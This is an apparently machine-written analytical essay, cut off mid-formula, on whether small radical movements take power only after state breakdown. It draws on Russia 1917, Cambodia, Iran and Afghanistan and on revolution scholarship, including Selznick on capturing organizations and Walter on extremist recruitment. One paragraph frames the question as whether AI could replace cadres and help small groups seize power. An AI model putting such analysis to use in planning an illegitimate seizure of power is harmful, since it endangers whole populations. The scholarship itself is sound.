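# State breakdown as the precondition for seizures of power by small radical movements

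## Five takeovers and the claim drawn from them

State breakdown, or collapse, occurs when a government can no longer get its army, police and officials to carry out its orders across the country. In the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, several radical movements (organized groups outside the government that wanted to replace the political order, not just the people in office) took power during or after such a breakdown. Historians and social scientists disagree about how much the breakdown explains. Some think the collapse was the rare and decisive event, and that the movement needed to do little more than be present to benefit from it. Others think the movement's organization decided the outcome, or that the movement itself brought the state down.

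Most of these movements looked marginal a few years before they governed. In January 1917 Vladimir Lenin, in exile in Zurich, told an audience of young socialists that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. Cambodia's communists were guerrillas in remote provinces in 1969. At the start of 1978 Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini was in his fourteenth year of exile from Iran, and in 1993 the Taliban did not yet exist. Success on this scale is rare. The sociologist Jeff Goodwin's *No Other Way Out* (2001) lists eighteen major social revolutions from 1789 to 1989, including those in Russia, Cambodia and Iran.

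### The takeovers

In Russia, Tsar Nicholas II abdicated in March 1917, during the First World War, after the garrison of the capital, Petrograd, had sided with the crowds. A Provisional Government replaced him, but the Petrograd Soviet, the city's council of workers and soldiers, told the troops to elect committees and put all weapons under the committees' control. Between 100,000 and 150,000 men deserted in the first few weeks, according to *Revolution in the Army* from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, took Petrograd on November 7 (October 25 in the calendar Russia then used).

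General Lon Nol took power in Cambodia in a 1970 coup and ruled with American support while fighting a growing communist insurgency, the Khmer Rouge. By early 1975 his army held little beyond the capital, Phnom Penh, and some provincial towns, and it depended on American airlifts for supplies. The Khmer Rouge entered Phnom Penh on April 17, 1975.

Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi left Iran in January 1979 after a year of mass protests and strikes. His army was large, well equipped and still under its commanders. On February 11 those commanders declared it neutral, and Khomeini's followers took over the government.

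The Taliban, a movement that began among religious students and former fighters in southern Afghanistan in 1994, captured Kabul in September 1996. The old communist state's army had broken up among rival militias in 1992, when President Najibullah fell after the Soviet Union stopped supporting him. Some of those militias had formed the government that the Taliban drove out of Kabul.

An American-led invasion drove the Taliban from power in 2001, and they fought the republic that replaced them for twenty years. In August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, Afghan soldiers surrendered under negotiated deals or went home, the provincial capitals fell in a little over a week, and President Ashraf Ghani fled on the day the Taliban reached Kabul. Of the five takeovers, this one least fits the pattern of a marginal newcomer, because the Taliban had governed before and had been fighting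 for two decades.

Each of these was a seizure of power, meaning that a group took control of the capital and the central government outside the established rules. Each date marks only one point in a longer process. Goodwin says of his own list that a revolution usually takes years and that the conventional date records the fall of the old regime.

### What breaks down

An opportunity is a condition outside a movement's control that makes a seizure of power feasible, and state breakdown is the chief example. A movement's cadres are the committed, trained members who recruit, organize, command and administer for it. They are part of its organizational capacity, which is what it can get done through its members, money, discipline and communications. A binding constraint is the factor that limits the result, so increasing anything else changes little until that factor eases.

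Suppose that nearly everyone in a town rides the buses, and a minicab firm with six cars carries the few who don't. If the firm trained ten more drivers, it would carry hardly anyone extra, because the passengers are all on the bus. Its binding constraint is passengers, not drivers (its cadres). Then the bus drivers stop taking orders from the depot. That is the breakdown, and the crowd at the bus stops is the firm's opportunity. The number of cars and drivers may well set the limit now, particularly if a second minicab firm is working the same streets. But if the firm had spent months persuading the bus drivers to walk out, the crowd would be partly its own doing, and "opportunity" would be the wrong word.

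Writers on revolution use "breakdown" to mean different things. Sometimes they mean that the state has lost its monopoly of force because another armed body holds territory and the government cannot dislodge it. Goodwin objects to treating this as the end of a state. He argues that a country with an invading army or a strong insurgency on its soil still has a state, and he prefers to define the state as an organization that claims a monopoly of legitimate violence and tries to enforce it. In Cambodia, for example, Lon Nol's government lost most of the countryside years before it lost the capital, and in between it still commanded an army and received ambassadors.

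Breakdown can also mean a paralysed administration, whose orders nobody carries out. The sociologist Randall Collins, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces, traces this condition to a fiscal crisis so deep that whoever takes over the government inherits it. In time the soldiers, police and officials who should keep order become too disaffected to do so. Iran came close to paralysis in the winter of 1978–79, although the government faced no rebel army. Strikes shut down the oil industry and emptied government offices while the Shah still had his troops.

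A third possibility is that the government is vacant or divided. The standard term for a divided government is the sociologist Charles Tilly's "revolutionary situation", in which two or more blocs make incompatible claims to be the state and each commands the loyalty of a significant part of the population. Colin Beck's *Revolutions Against the State* adopts this definition and adds that the blocs must also hold different visions of the social or political order. Russia was in this position for much of 1917, when a Provisional Government and a soviet existed side by side.

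A vacancy, by contrast, can be brief and leave the army intact. In an essay excerpted in History News Network's *Why revolutions succeed or fail (what sociologists say)*, Collins gives the example of Paris in February 1848. Some 30,000 troops mostly stood by uneasily while crowds gathered, one politician after another declined to become prime minister, and within three days the king had fled. When radical workers rose again in June, the army kept its discipline and crushed them within five days. Collins calls February 1848 a "tipping point" revolution and distinguishes it from the revolutions of 1789 and 1917, which had much deeper roots in the structure of the state.

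One kind of failure can cause another. Goodwin notes that where officials owe their posts to a ruler personally, the fall of the regime may bring down the whole state. Still, the kinds of failure differ enough that the choice of definition can settle part of the argument in advance. Shevsky (2022), in *Mechanisms of State Disintegration. A Global Analysis*, quotes the sociologist Jack Goldstone's definition of state breakdown, which includes popular uprisings along with a crisis of central authority. Collins's definition includes popular mobilization from below. Under these definitions, the finding that revolutions succeed only in broken-down states is partly circular, because popular revolt is already part of what counts as breakdown.

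Shevsky makes a different objection, that such criteria include any serious upheaval. Goldstone's cases include the Fronde, a seventeenth-century revolt of French elites that the monarchy survived. Shevsky therefore also requires that the state lose territory and change how it describes itself, and a search of political databases then yields ten cases between 1971 and 2014. Cambodia in 1975 and Iran in 1979 are not among them. Afghanistan is, but under 2001, when the Taliban lost power. Shevsky allows that the list may be incomplete, but if it were complete, the Khmer Rouge and Khomeini would have won without a state collapse. A test of whether soldiers and officials still carry out the government's orders avoids both problems, because it does not require the state to lose territory and can be applied without counting the uprising as part of the breakdown.

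### Three claims in one

The statement that small radical movements win because states collapse contains three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

Breakdown may be necessary, in the sense that no such movement takes power while the government still commands its army, police and officials. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, in *France, Russia, China*, held that revolutionary leaders could have great impact after such a breakdown, "then, and only then". There is wide agreement about the army in particular. The political scientist Zoltan Barany (2013), in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, cites Lenin's remark that no mass revolution can triumph without help from part of the old regime's forces, and concludes that a revolution needs the army's backing or at least its neutrality. He does not think the army's response is the only predictor of success.

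Neutrality is a weaker requirement than breakdown, though, because generals who keep their men in barracks may still have a sound army that could be used for or against the newcomers. The claim also risks being trivial. Any movement that holds the capital has got past the soldiers who were guarding it, so an army that was beaten or absent on the last day proves little. The claim has content only if the government's orders had stopped working some time before the final push. If the movement was the main reason they stopped working, breakdown may still have been necessary, but it was not good fortune from outside.

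State breakdown is not sufficient for a radical movement to take power. Somalia is on Shevsky's list for 1991, and for years afterwards no movement governed the whole country. Collapse may still make a radical takeover likely, but the five takeovers cannot show whether it does, because all five are successes. Goodwin warns that comparing successful revolutions only with one another can lead researchers to mistake conditions that are common in all sorts of countries for the much rarer causes of revolution. Finding out how often collapse ends in radical rule requires counting the collapses that ended in something else.

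The remaining claim is that organization makes little difference once the state has broken down. If so, a well-run party and a badly run one in the same collapse would have about the same chance of taking power, and luck or an opponent's blunder would decide the outcome. This is hard to judge from a single case such as Petrograd in November 1917. When the Bolsheviks seized the city, the moderate socialists walked out of the national congress of soviets in protest and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Russian Revolution*, "essentially left" the Bolsheviks and their allies to form a government. The Bolsheviks failed to win a majority in elections held that month. Their takeover could show that a disciplined minority beats larger, more loosely organized rivals, or that the rivals lost through their own mistakes. Both readings are compatible with the state having already broken down.

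How the claims combine matters more than whether any one of them is true. If breakdown is necessary and organization then decides who benefits, a movement is limited by the lack of a collapse until one happens and by its own organization afterwards, as with the two minicab firms. If organization makes little difference even then, a movement waiting for collapse gains little from another thousand cadres. The scholarship is divided in a similar way. Beck describes state-centred explanations, which give little weight to movements' motives and actions, and a competing body of work on mobilization, which looks at how people build coalitions, join through networks and withstand repression. He thinks the two together account for much of what needs explaining, which leaves open how much weight each should have in a given case.

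Even the word "small" is disputed, mostly because a movement's size can change greatly between the start of a crisis and the takeover. Nearly any movement is small if measured early enough. The Bolsheviks grew between the two revolutions of 1917, and the Khmer Rouge grew through five years of civil war. In Iran, size also depends on whether one counts only the few clerics and organizers around Khomeini or also the enormous crowds that marched for him. Goodwin reserves the word "revolution" for takeovers that mobilize large numbers of people, so by that definition a group that is still tiny when it captures the capital has carried out a coup and is excluded from the comparison.

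The timing of the growth is more informative than either figure. If recruits joined after the army had disintegrated, that is consistent with collapse being the limiting factor. If they joined earlier, while the government could still arrest and shoot people for joining, the movement's organization explains more of its success.

Artificial intelligence matters here because it may become able to do work that movements have so far needed cadres to do. If small movements can seize power only after the state breaks down, and organization makes little difference from then on, AI would add little to their chances, but if organization decides who wins, it could add a great deal.

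## The view that the state must fail first

Most scholars of revolution accept some version of the idea that a state has to fail before radicals can replace it, and Beck describes the state-centred approach as the closest thing the field has to a paradigm. Theda Skocpol developed its best-known form in a 1976 article and the book *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). She wanted to explain social revolutions, in which revolt from below accompanies rapid change in a country's institutions and classes. Her clearest examples were France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China between 1911 and 1949. Peasants in many countries had reason to revolt, yet very few countries had such a revolution. Citing the historian Christopher Lasch's line that "not oppression, but weakness, breeds revolution", Skocpol attributed much of this difference to the weakness of the state.

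### From foreign pressure to collapse

Skocpol's three countries were agrarian bureaucracies, her term for societies in which a partly bureaucratic central state and a landed upper class divided control and taxation of the peasants between them. The state needed the landlords' cooperation to collect taxes, and the landlords needed the state's soldiers to collect rents. This arrangement came under strain as Britain, and later other countries, industrialized. Richer rivals could pay for better armies and navies, so any government that had to fight or deter them needed more revenue. But it could take only so much from the peasants, and almost any serious reform of taxes or the economy threatened the landed class.

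Skocpol argued that what happened next depended on who staffed the state. In Japan and in nineteenth-century Russia, senior officials mostly had no large estates to protect, and they pushed through reforms that hurt landowners. In France and China, landowners held posts in the administration and could use them to obstruct reform.

In France, the obstruction came from the *parlements*, law courts whose wealthy judges the king could not dismiss. France fought in every general European war of the eighteenth century, and its part in the American War of Independence finally exhausted its credit. When ministers tried again to reform taxes in 1787 and 1788, the judges rallied the privileged classes against them. In China, local gentry had raised militias and regional armies to put down the Taiping Rebellion in the mid-nineteenth century, and in the process had gained the power to collect and spend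 various taxes. After 1895, war indemnities, foreign loans and military spending wrecked the central government's budget. The government's decision in 1911 to buy up a railway in which the Sichuan gentry had invested set off an uprising, and one province after another declared independence.

The Russian state collapsed for a different reason. Its officials had carried out reforms, but the First World War demanded more than the state could supply. The argument that landowners blocked reform from inside the state therefore explains two of the three collapses.

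A bankrupt government can survive if its troops obey. Skocpol draws here on Katharine Chorley's *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), a comparative study of how armies behave in revolts. Skocpol reports Chorley's conclusion that officers in preindustrial societies generally protect the interests of the privileged class from which they come. French officers in 1787–88 were therefore reluctant to put down protests that their own class was leading. By the time the conflict had become one between rich and poor, ordinary soldiers were unreliable too. Many men of the Gardes Françaises, a regiment in Paris, had married working-class Parisian women, and they went over to the revolution in July 1789. Other soldiers went home to help with the harvest and returned with tales of peasant revolt.

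An army can thus fail through its officers or its ranks, for different reasons. Chorley's rule also implies that officers will normally fight a movement of the poor. A radical group gains from officers' disloyalty only if the crisis begins as a dispute among the privileged, or if the officers have lost control of their men.

Even then, the collapse might have led only to squabbling within the elite. A social revolution also required peasants to revolt, and Skocpol thought they could do so on their own only where they had institutions for acting together and were free of a landlord's daily supervision. French villages had assemblies and managed common land, and Russian peasant communes periodically redistributed land among their members. Villagers attacked landlords once the central government could no longer send troops to protect them. One count of rural disturbances in Russia in 1917 has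 4,954 against landlords and 324 against better-off peasants. Skocpol saw these peasants as backward-looking rebels who were defending customary rights by traditional means and had not been converted by radicals.

The revolutionary leaders come last in this sequence. They were mostly lawyers, minor officials and university-educated people, and in Skocpol's words they "never could have created revolutionary crises on their own". Once the army and administration had failed and the villages had risen, these groups competed to rebuild the state. To win, a group had to create or capture an army or party that could restore order, and it had to accept the peasants' gains. Organization therefore matters in this theory, but only after the state has broken down. *Happy Anniversary?* (Lawson, 2019) quotes a blunter version from the 1979 book: "revolutions are not made, they come".

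China fits this view least well. The imperial state fell in 1911, but the Communists did not take power until 1949. Chinese landlords controlled local militias and poor relief, so peasants in settled areas could not rise against them unaided. After the Nationalist government forced the Communists out of the cities in 1927, they spent years building an army and an administration in remote regions, and began organizing villages against landlords in earnest only around 1940. Skocpol attributes this path to China's social structure, not to the party's ideology, and calls China the exception that proves the rule. She may be right about ideology, but the party's own soldiers and cadres provided the protection that let peasants revolt, so it is hard to see how those cadres were secondary.

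### Comparing successes with failures

Three revolutions are too few for statistical analysis, so Skocpol compared them with similar countries that had no revolution, or a failed one, and looked for what those countries lacked. Her main comparisons are roughly as follows.

| Case | Administration and army | Could peasants revolt on their own? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1789 | Broke down | Yes | Social revolution |
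| Russia, 1917 | Broke down | Yes | Social revolution |
| China, 1911–49 | Broke down | Not in settled areas, without Communist protection | Social revolution after decades of conflict |
| Russia, 1905 | Army held | Yes | Revolution failed |
| Prussia, 1848 | Army held | No | Revolution failed |

The Prussian king hesitated for a year to use his troops, but they stayed loyal, under landowning officers and with peasants from the great eastern estates in the ranks, and crushed the German revolutions in 1849–50. A government that hesitates has not necessarily broken down, because the test is whether its troops obey when it gives the order. The two Russian cases are the closest comparison in the table, since many of the same groups took part in both, twelve years apart, and the main difference was whether the tsar could rely on the army.

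### Goldstone's three pressures

Jack Goldstone studied with Skocpol at Harvard but came to disagree with her view that peasants' grievances were more or less constant. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, recalls thinking that ordinary people's fortunes had risen and fallen over the centuries, and that some periods were much riper for revolt than others. He had also noticed that revolutions cluster in time, as in the mid-seventeenth century and around 1800. If state crises, elite quarrels and popular anger varied independently, they would coincide only by chance. He looked for something that could cause all three, and settled on population growth.

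His theory, which he set out in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), has three components:

- **State fiscal distress.** More people push up prices, and customary taxes fail to keep pace. Armies grow and cost more. The government has to find new revenue from people who will fight to keep it.
- **Elite competition.** Rising rents and expanding towns create more families who expect high office, while a government short of money cannot create enough posts for them. The losers turn against the winners and against the state.
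- **Mass mobilization potential.** Real wages fall, job seekers crowd into cities, and the share of young people rises. Protest becomes easier to organize and harder to control.

Goldstone found that population grew substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion he examined from the period 1500–1900. Population hardly grew in roughly 1450–1550 and 1660–1760, when Europe, China and the Ottoman Empire were largely free of such upheavals. For England, he combined measures of the three components into a Political Stress Indicator. It was low and stable before the seventeenth century, peaked between 1640 and 1660, the years of civil war and republic, and then declined.

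None of the components measures anything about a revolutionary party. Mass mobilization potential depends on how many people are poor, young and living close together, whether or not anyone has organized them. On this account, radical groups are interchangeable. Skocpol, who sat on Goldstone's doctoral committee, told him that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure. The objection has some force, though it also applies to her own account of peasants.

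High stress does not always end in collapse. Goldstone's indicator also identifies the English reform movement of the early nineteenth century, which ended in legislation. In a review of Peter Turchin's later work extending the theory, Goldstone reports that the same pattern led to revolution, civil war or some other violent breakdown in 75% of past cases. The pattern is a sign of serious trouble, but it does not show who will govern afterwards.

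### Which states produce movements and which ones fall

Jeff Goodwin asks separately where strong revolutionary movements form and which of them win. His cases come from Southeast Asia, Central America and Eastern Europe during the Cold War.

Few people will risk their lives against a government that seems to have little to do with their problems, or one that might grant them something if they vote or petition. Goodwin therefore expects movements to grow under regimes that exclude their opponents and use violence against them. Weak policing also helps because it leaves a movement somewhere to survive. Poverty alone does not reliably predict where movements will grow. In Honduras, Goodwin notes, social and economic conditions were at least as bad as in neighbouring countries, but no strong revolutionary movement appeared.

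In passages that Beissinger quotes in *Location and Rebellion*, Goodwin places successful revolutions mainly in "disorganized states" whose power reaches only part of the territory or population. He thinks they are unlikely where a professional bureaucracy governs the whole country. In what Max Weber called patrimonial states, by contrast, officials hold their posts through loyalty or kinship rather than training. At the extreme, a personal dictator excludes even the wealthy, who then have less reason to defend him. Guerrilla movements fought the governments of Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala in the 1970s and 1980s. Only the Nicaraguan movement won, against the Somoza family's personal dictatorship.

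Goodwin is more cautious than Skocpol about what causes state breakdown. He holds that every successful revolution involves a breakdown, but adds that revolutionary movements often cause it themselves, so "revolutionaries sometimes create their own opportunities".

### Why cadres come second

Committed revolutionaries are far more common than revolutions. Russia had them in 1905 as well as in 1917, and they existed across much of the world during the Cold War, mostly under governments that outlasted them. Their presence therefore cannot by itself explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed. The obedience of the army did differ between the successes and the failures, so state breakdown is the binding constraint. While the army obeys, recruiting more cadres mostly leads to more arrests.

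Another reason comes from Goodwin, who argues that some state practices form revolutionary movements "as effectively as the best professional revolutionaries", by leaving aggrieved people no other outlet. Recruitment then depends more on the government's conduct than on the recruiters' skill.

The argument's weak point is that it treats a movement as either present or absent, although movements differ enormously in size and competence. Evidence that cadres are secondary would include both strong movements that lost to obedient armies and weak movements that won after a state collapsed. Goodwin's book has several cases of the first kind. Cases of the second are harder to identify because movements tend to grow so much before they win.

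### Three objections

Critics complain that the theory rests on very few cases. Lawson thinks Skocpol's failed revolutions were too unlike her successful ones for the comparison to isolate a cause, and Prussia did differ from France in many ways. Skocpol conceded that her coverage of the negative cases was far from complete, but defended comparison as the right method when there are too many variables and too few cases. Lawson's objection also largely doesn't apply to the Russian pair. His other example is Germany, where conditions looked favourable in 1919 and 1923 but no revolution succeeded. Skocpol did not hold that breakdown guarantees a revolution, and she could answer that Germany lacked the peasant revolt her theory also requires.

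A more serious problem is that the argument becomes circular when scholars treat a movement's victory as the evidence that the state had broken down. Goodwin accepts that breakdown is "implicit in the very definition of revolution". Beissinger warns that explanations based on state capacity become circular when scholars use them to account for outcomes.

The obvious remedy is to measure the state's condition before anyone has won. Goldstone's indicator does this by using wages, prices and revenues, which are on record whatever happened next. He worked it out in detail for England before extending it to other countries, which gives some protection against adjusting the theory to fit known outcomes. Turchin recommends using several measures of each component and checking whether they agree. His study of the United States used about forty measures.

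Beissinger tested this view much more broadly, comparing state capacity in the year before each revolutionary episode began across 165 countries from 1900 to 2014. His measures included soldiers per head, tax revenue, the quality of administration, school enrolment and the number of post offices. On an overall index from 0 to 1, countries averaged 0.42 before a mainly rural revolution and 0.56, almost the same as the global average of 0.57, before a mainly urban one. After he allowed for population, income and type of regime, weak capacity still predicted rural revolutions but not urban ones. Urban revolutions depended more on temporary vulnerabilities, such as a contested election under an authoritarian regime or a wave of revolutions abroad, any one of which more than quadrupled the risk. Since 1985, more than two-thirds of revolutionary episodes have been mainly urban.

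This weakens the case for predicting revolutions from weak institutions. It does less damage to the claim that governments must lose their armies before radicals can win, because Beissinger counts revolutions that began, including those that failed, and because chronic weakness is not the same as breakdown. A government with a large, well-funded army scores highly on state strength but may be helpless two months later if the soldiers stop obeying. A test of the claim about victory therefore has to examine the government's last months. If the troops obeyed until the movement defeated them in battle, the state did not fail first, and the case counts against the claim.

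A third objection is about scope. Skocpol wrote about agrarian bureaucracies under pressure from industrializing rivals, and of the five takeovers only Russia's clearly fits that description. Lawson points out that she presented the theory as limited to her three cases but later made wider claims for it, and that in the year her book appeared, Iran and Nicaragua had urban revolutions without a major international crisis. She later applied the theory to Iran, but had to amend it. The objection is sound against her account of why states collapse. It matters less for the narrower claim that they must collapse before a takeover, because Goldstone and Goodwin reached a similar conclusion by studying different countries and causes.

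### Fifty movements and their opportunities

Researchers have also studied whether movements need a political opportunity to arise at all. Goodwin and the sociologist James Jasper led a project in which analysts read the main studies of fifty movements, from French peasant revolts in 1789 to the Taliban, and judged whether each of four kinds of political opportunity had been clearly important. *Are Protestors Opportunists?* reports their judgments.

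| Kind of opportunity | Cases out of 50 | Iran, 1978–79 | Taliban, 1994–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing access to the political system | 8 | No | No |
| Divisions or conflicts within the elite | 24 | No | No |
| Elite allies | 24 | No | Yes |
| Declining repression | 7 | No | No |

None of the four factors was important in nineteen of the fifty cases. Fifteen of those nineteen were American movements, including Alcoholics Anonymous and hip-hop, which were not trying to overthrow a government, so the nineteen are weaker evidence against theories based on opportunity than their number suggests. Sixteen of the fifty cases are classed purely as rebellions or revolutions. Only two of these, Iran and Ireland's Easter Rising of 1916, lacked any important factor, while thirteen involved a divided elite or elite allies. Declining repression was important in only four.

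The coding concerns how movements arose, not whether they took power, so it cannot show that breakdown was unnecessary for victory. The sociologist Charles Kurzman scored Iran negative in all four categories, meaning that the movement grew without any of these openings. This does not conflict with the army's declaration of neutrality in February 1979. The Taliban's scores are even harder to interpret because the Afghan state had broken up in 1992, two years before the movement began. The four categories describe changes in how a government treats its challengers, and none covers a country without a functioning government.

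The coding does undermine the assumption that a movement must wait for the state to weaken before it can grow. Goodwin likewise says that revolutionary movements in particular can emerge when opportunities are negligible or even shrinking. Organizers may therefore have much to do while the army still obeys orders, even if they cannot yet take power.

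## The views that organization decides and that challengers cause the collapse

When a government loses its army, every group that wants power gets the same opportunity. The Bolsheviks shared that opportunity with other socialist parties, and the Taliban shared it with the militias that had divided Afghanistan. Because all the contenders faced the same breakdown, it cannot explain why one of them won. Some writers therefore credit the winner's discipline, which can let a group beat larger rivals. Others think challengers can cause the breakdown by changing what soldiers and civilians expect one another to do.

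### Small parties and large organizations

Lenin made the best-known case for discipline. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) he called for a party built around full-time revolutionaries who could evade the police and act together on central instructions.

Philip Selznick's *The Organizational Weapon* (1960, first published in 1952) analysed how Bolshevik-type parties operate. Whereas an ordinary party mostly wants its members' votes and dues, a Bolshevik-type party trains its members as agents whom it can send wherever it needs them, and it uses them to gain control of labour unions, voluntary associations and "front" organizations. If a union had 10,000 members but only 300 came to meetings, a hundred people who always attended, stayed to the end and voted together would have a good chance of winning the union's offices, and with them control of its newspaper, its funds and its power to call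 a strike. Blumer, in *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, thought the book also revealed a good deal about the basic lines of control in modern society.

On this account, a small movement can be powerful if its members hold the right posts. The method should work especially well during a state breakdown, when people may still obey a union or a soldiers' committee after they have stopped obeying ministers. It is less useful where war has destroyed such bodies. Communists also used this method in the United States, where they never came close to taking power, so it cannot be sufficient on its own.

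Samuel Huntington's *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) makes a broader case for organization. Beck classes Huntington with the theorists of social strain, who thought revolution more likely where economic development outpaced political modernization. In such countries newly educated and urban people demand a say in politics that the existing institutions don't give them. Huntington argued that power would go to whoever could organize these people, and he thought Leninist parties were unusually good at it.

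He also distinguished two orders of events. In the "Western" pattern, which he saw in France and Russia, the old institutions collapse, then new groups enter politics, and new institutions come last. In the "Eastern" pattern, which he saw in Vietnam and the later stages of the Chinese revolution, revolutionaries first mobilize people and build institutions in areas they hold, and the old government falls last. Organization matters in both patterns, but it comes before the collapse only in the Eastern one.

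China is the strongest of these examples because the Communists survived so long between the fall of the empire and their own victory. The essay *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution* follows the historian Lucien Bianco in treating the party's organization and strategy as vital to its success. It adds that more detailed studies since 1979 have found several points where events could have gone differently, so the conditions Skocpol listed were not enough to produce the revolution.

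### Why extremists can outcompete moderates

The political scientist Barbara Walter looked for the source of discipline in ideology. In *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017), she asked why the Islamic State and Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaida's branch in Syria, had attracted more recruits, foreign fighters and money than moderate rebels, although most Muslims rejected their aims. In one survey, 99% of Muslims in Lebanon had an unfavourable opinion of the Islamic State. She argues that an extreme ideology, meaning one far from majority opinion, helps with problems that all rebel leaders face. Some leaders may adopt one for that reason without believing it.

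One problem for rebel leaders is recruitment, because most people who want a new government would prefer that somebody else did the fighting. Leaders can pay recruits, let them loot, or punish people who stay out, but these methods use up money or goodwill. A religious movement can promise rewards in the afterlife and threaten damnation or excommunication while using very little of either. Such a movement attracts zealots early, and they fight hard. Their victories then bring in more practical people who want to be on the winning side. Some fighters left the moderate Free Syrian Army for the Islamic State because they thought it was better funded and better organized.

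Leaders also need to know which volunteers will keep fighting when nobody is watching them. A training camp can test commitment, but the organization has to fund it, whereas strict rules put the burden on the recruit. Someone who gives up friends and family and accepts harsh punishment for small offences probably hasn't joined for an easy living. Al-Nusra also sent new recruits straight to the front. This screening leaves fewer people who are likely to shirk, change sides or betray the group. Recruits worry that a leader may be an opportunist, and they have more reason to trust one who lives by the same rules.

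Even loyal supporters may desert if they expect the leaders to enrich themselves after victory. Walter thinks extremists can make more believable promises because their ideology sets out how they should govern, religious authorities can judge them by it, and true believers in the ranks may punish a leader who abandons it.

These advantages matter most where several groups compete for the same recruits, people know little about the groups, and few institutions restrain whoever takes office. State breakdown tends to produce all of these conditions, so the argument fits the contest among would-be successors well. Walter finds some support in the wars in Iraq and Syria, where Shia factions were fewer than Sunni ones, had stronger local roots, and radicalized less.

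The evidence that extremism wins wars is weaker. Walter notes that Ahrar al-Sham, a less extreme Syrian group, was by some assessments larger and more sophisticated than either the Islamic State or al-Nusra. She also acknowledges that al-Qaida's existing network of donors, or brutality, may explain part of the extremists' success. Extremism also has drawbacks, including powerful foreign enemies and a tendency to split. None of the Syrian or Iraqi groups she discusses had captured a national capital when she wrote. Al-Nusra's successor led the capture of Damascus in December 2024, but by then it had broken with al-Qaida and moderated its public programme. An extreme ideology may therefore help a group survive early competition but hinder it later.

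Researchers also define extremism differently. Joyce and Fortna warn in *Extremism and Terrorism* that researchers often call groups extremist because they do extreme things, which makes it circular to say that extremism caused those acts. Joyce and Fortna define extremism by the distance between a group's goals and the status quo, whereas Walter defines it by the distance from majority opinion. Where most people want sweeping change, a group that promises it is extreme by Joyce and Fortna's measure and moderate by Walter's. Walter's argument therefore applies less clearly to a movement whose central demand has become popular.

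### How one protester can become ten

The case that challengers cause the collapse begins with a puzzle the economist Timur Kuran described in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989): the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions astonished nearly everyone at the time but looked inevitable afterwards. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador in Petrograd reported some disorders but "nothing serious". In December 1978, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

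Kuran argues that people who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and penalties of taking a side in public against the discomfort of hiding a private opinion. Nobody expects to change the government single-handedly, so that hope plays no part in the choice. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer and more rewarding. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of public opposition at which they will change sides. People who privately hate the government have low thresholds, and its sincere supporters have the highest.

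Suppose ten people will each join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. Their thresholds on two successive days are as follows.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others needed on Monday | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Others needed on Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

On Monday, A protests alone. B and C would each come out if they saw two people, but they see only one, so they and everybody else stay at home. That evening a policeman insults B, whose threshold falls from two to one. On Tuesday, A comes out and B joins. C now sees two protesters and joins them, D sees three and joins, and so on until J, who needed nine others, becomes the tenth protester.

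The other nine people are no angrier than on Monday, and the average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. An opinion poll would hardly have shown the change, even if everyone had answered honestly. This is a cascade, a series of protests or defections in which each makes the next more likely by changing what people expect others to do. In *Now out of Never*, an article on Eastern Europe in 1989, Kuran argues that people who hid their opinions misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

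The Duck of Minerva blog post on the Arab uprisings, *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…*, describes a similar chain and concludes that a repressive regime with many aggrieved citizens could always fall suddenly. Whether one does depends on the whole set of thresholds. If D had needed four others instead of three, Tuesday's protest would have stopped at three people.

The example also shows what a cadre might add. If a movement had sent one committed member to stand beside A on Monday, B and C would have seen two people, and everyone else would have followed. In a town where everybody except A needed five others, the same cadre would have achieved nothing. Kuran gives leaders this kind of role, as people unusually able to detect a government's weakness and help expose it. But thresholds are private, so neither the organizer nor the police can be sure beforehand whether one more person would set off the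 rest. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* tests a refined version of Kuran's theory by computer simulation, and the cascades in its simulations are sweeping but rare.

A large protest is not in itself a state breakdown. Walder and Lu (2017), in *Collapse in an Authoritarian Regime*, note that some applications of threshold models attribute a regime's collapse to the size of the protest, a view that state-centred theorists dispute. Ten people in a square cannot bring down a government whose soldiers are willing to shoot them. To explain a breakdown, the model has to include the soldiers, police and officials, who may also defect by refusing orders, going home, surrendering by agreement or changing sides. A soldier who refuses alone runs a much greater risk than one who refuses along with the whole barracks. Kuran's model can accommodate this because it gives some people more weight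 than others, so that a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village.

The model also does not explain why B's threshold fell. A movement's agitators might have persuaded B, but a lost war or a police force that had stopped making arrests could have had the same effect. Cascades are therefore compatible with the view that the state fails first. They support the view that challengers cause the collapse only when the challengers lowered the thresholds and the government's forces had been obeying orders until then. Kuran limits the theory to sudden revolutions and excludes governments that fall after long civil wars, so it fits Petrograd in February 1917 or Iran better than Cambodia.

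### Violence as a signal

A movement may be able to change what people believe about each other. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, modelled how a vanguard, a small group of committed revolutionaries, might do this through guerrilla or terrorist attacks. Guerrillas need hiding places, recruits and information from the people around them, so a surprisingly successful series of attacks suggests that many people dislike the government. In the model, everyone already knows how large an uprising the government can withstand. The attacks change people's estimates of how many others would rise up, and so of how likely the government is to fall.

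The vanguard moves first, by choosing how much effort to put into violence. The amount of violence that follows is

*v* = *t* + *θ* + *η*,

where *t* is the vanguard's effort, *θ* is the average hostility to the government and *η* is luck. Citizens see the violence and decide whether to join an uprising, which succeeds if the share of the population taking part reaches a threshold *T*. A citizen joins if

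*p* × *γ* × *θᵢ* ≥ *k*.

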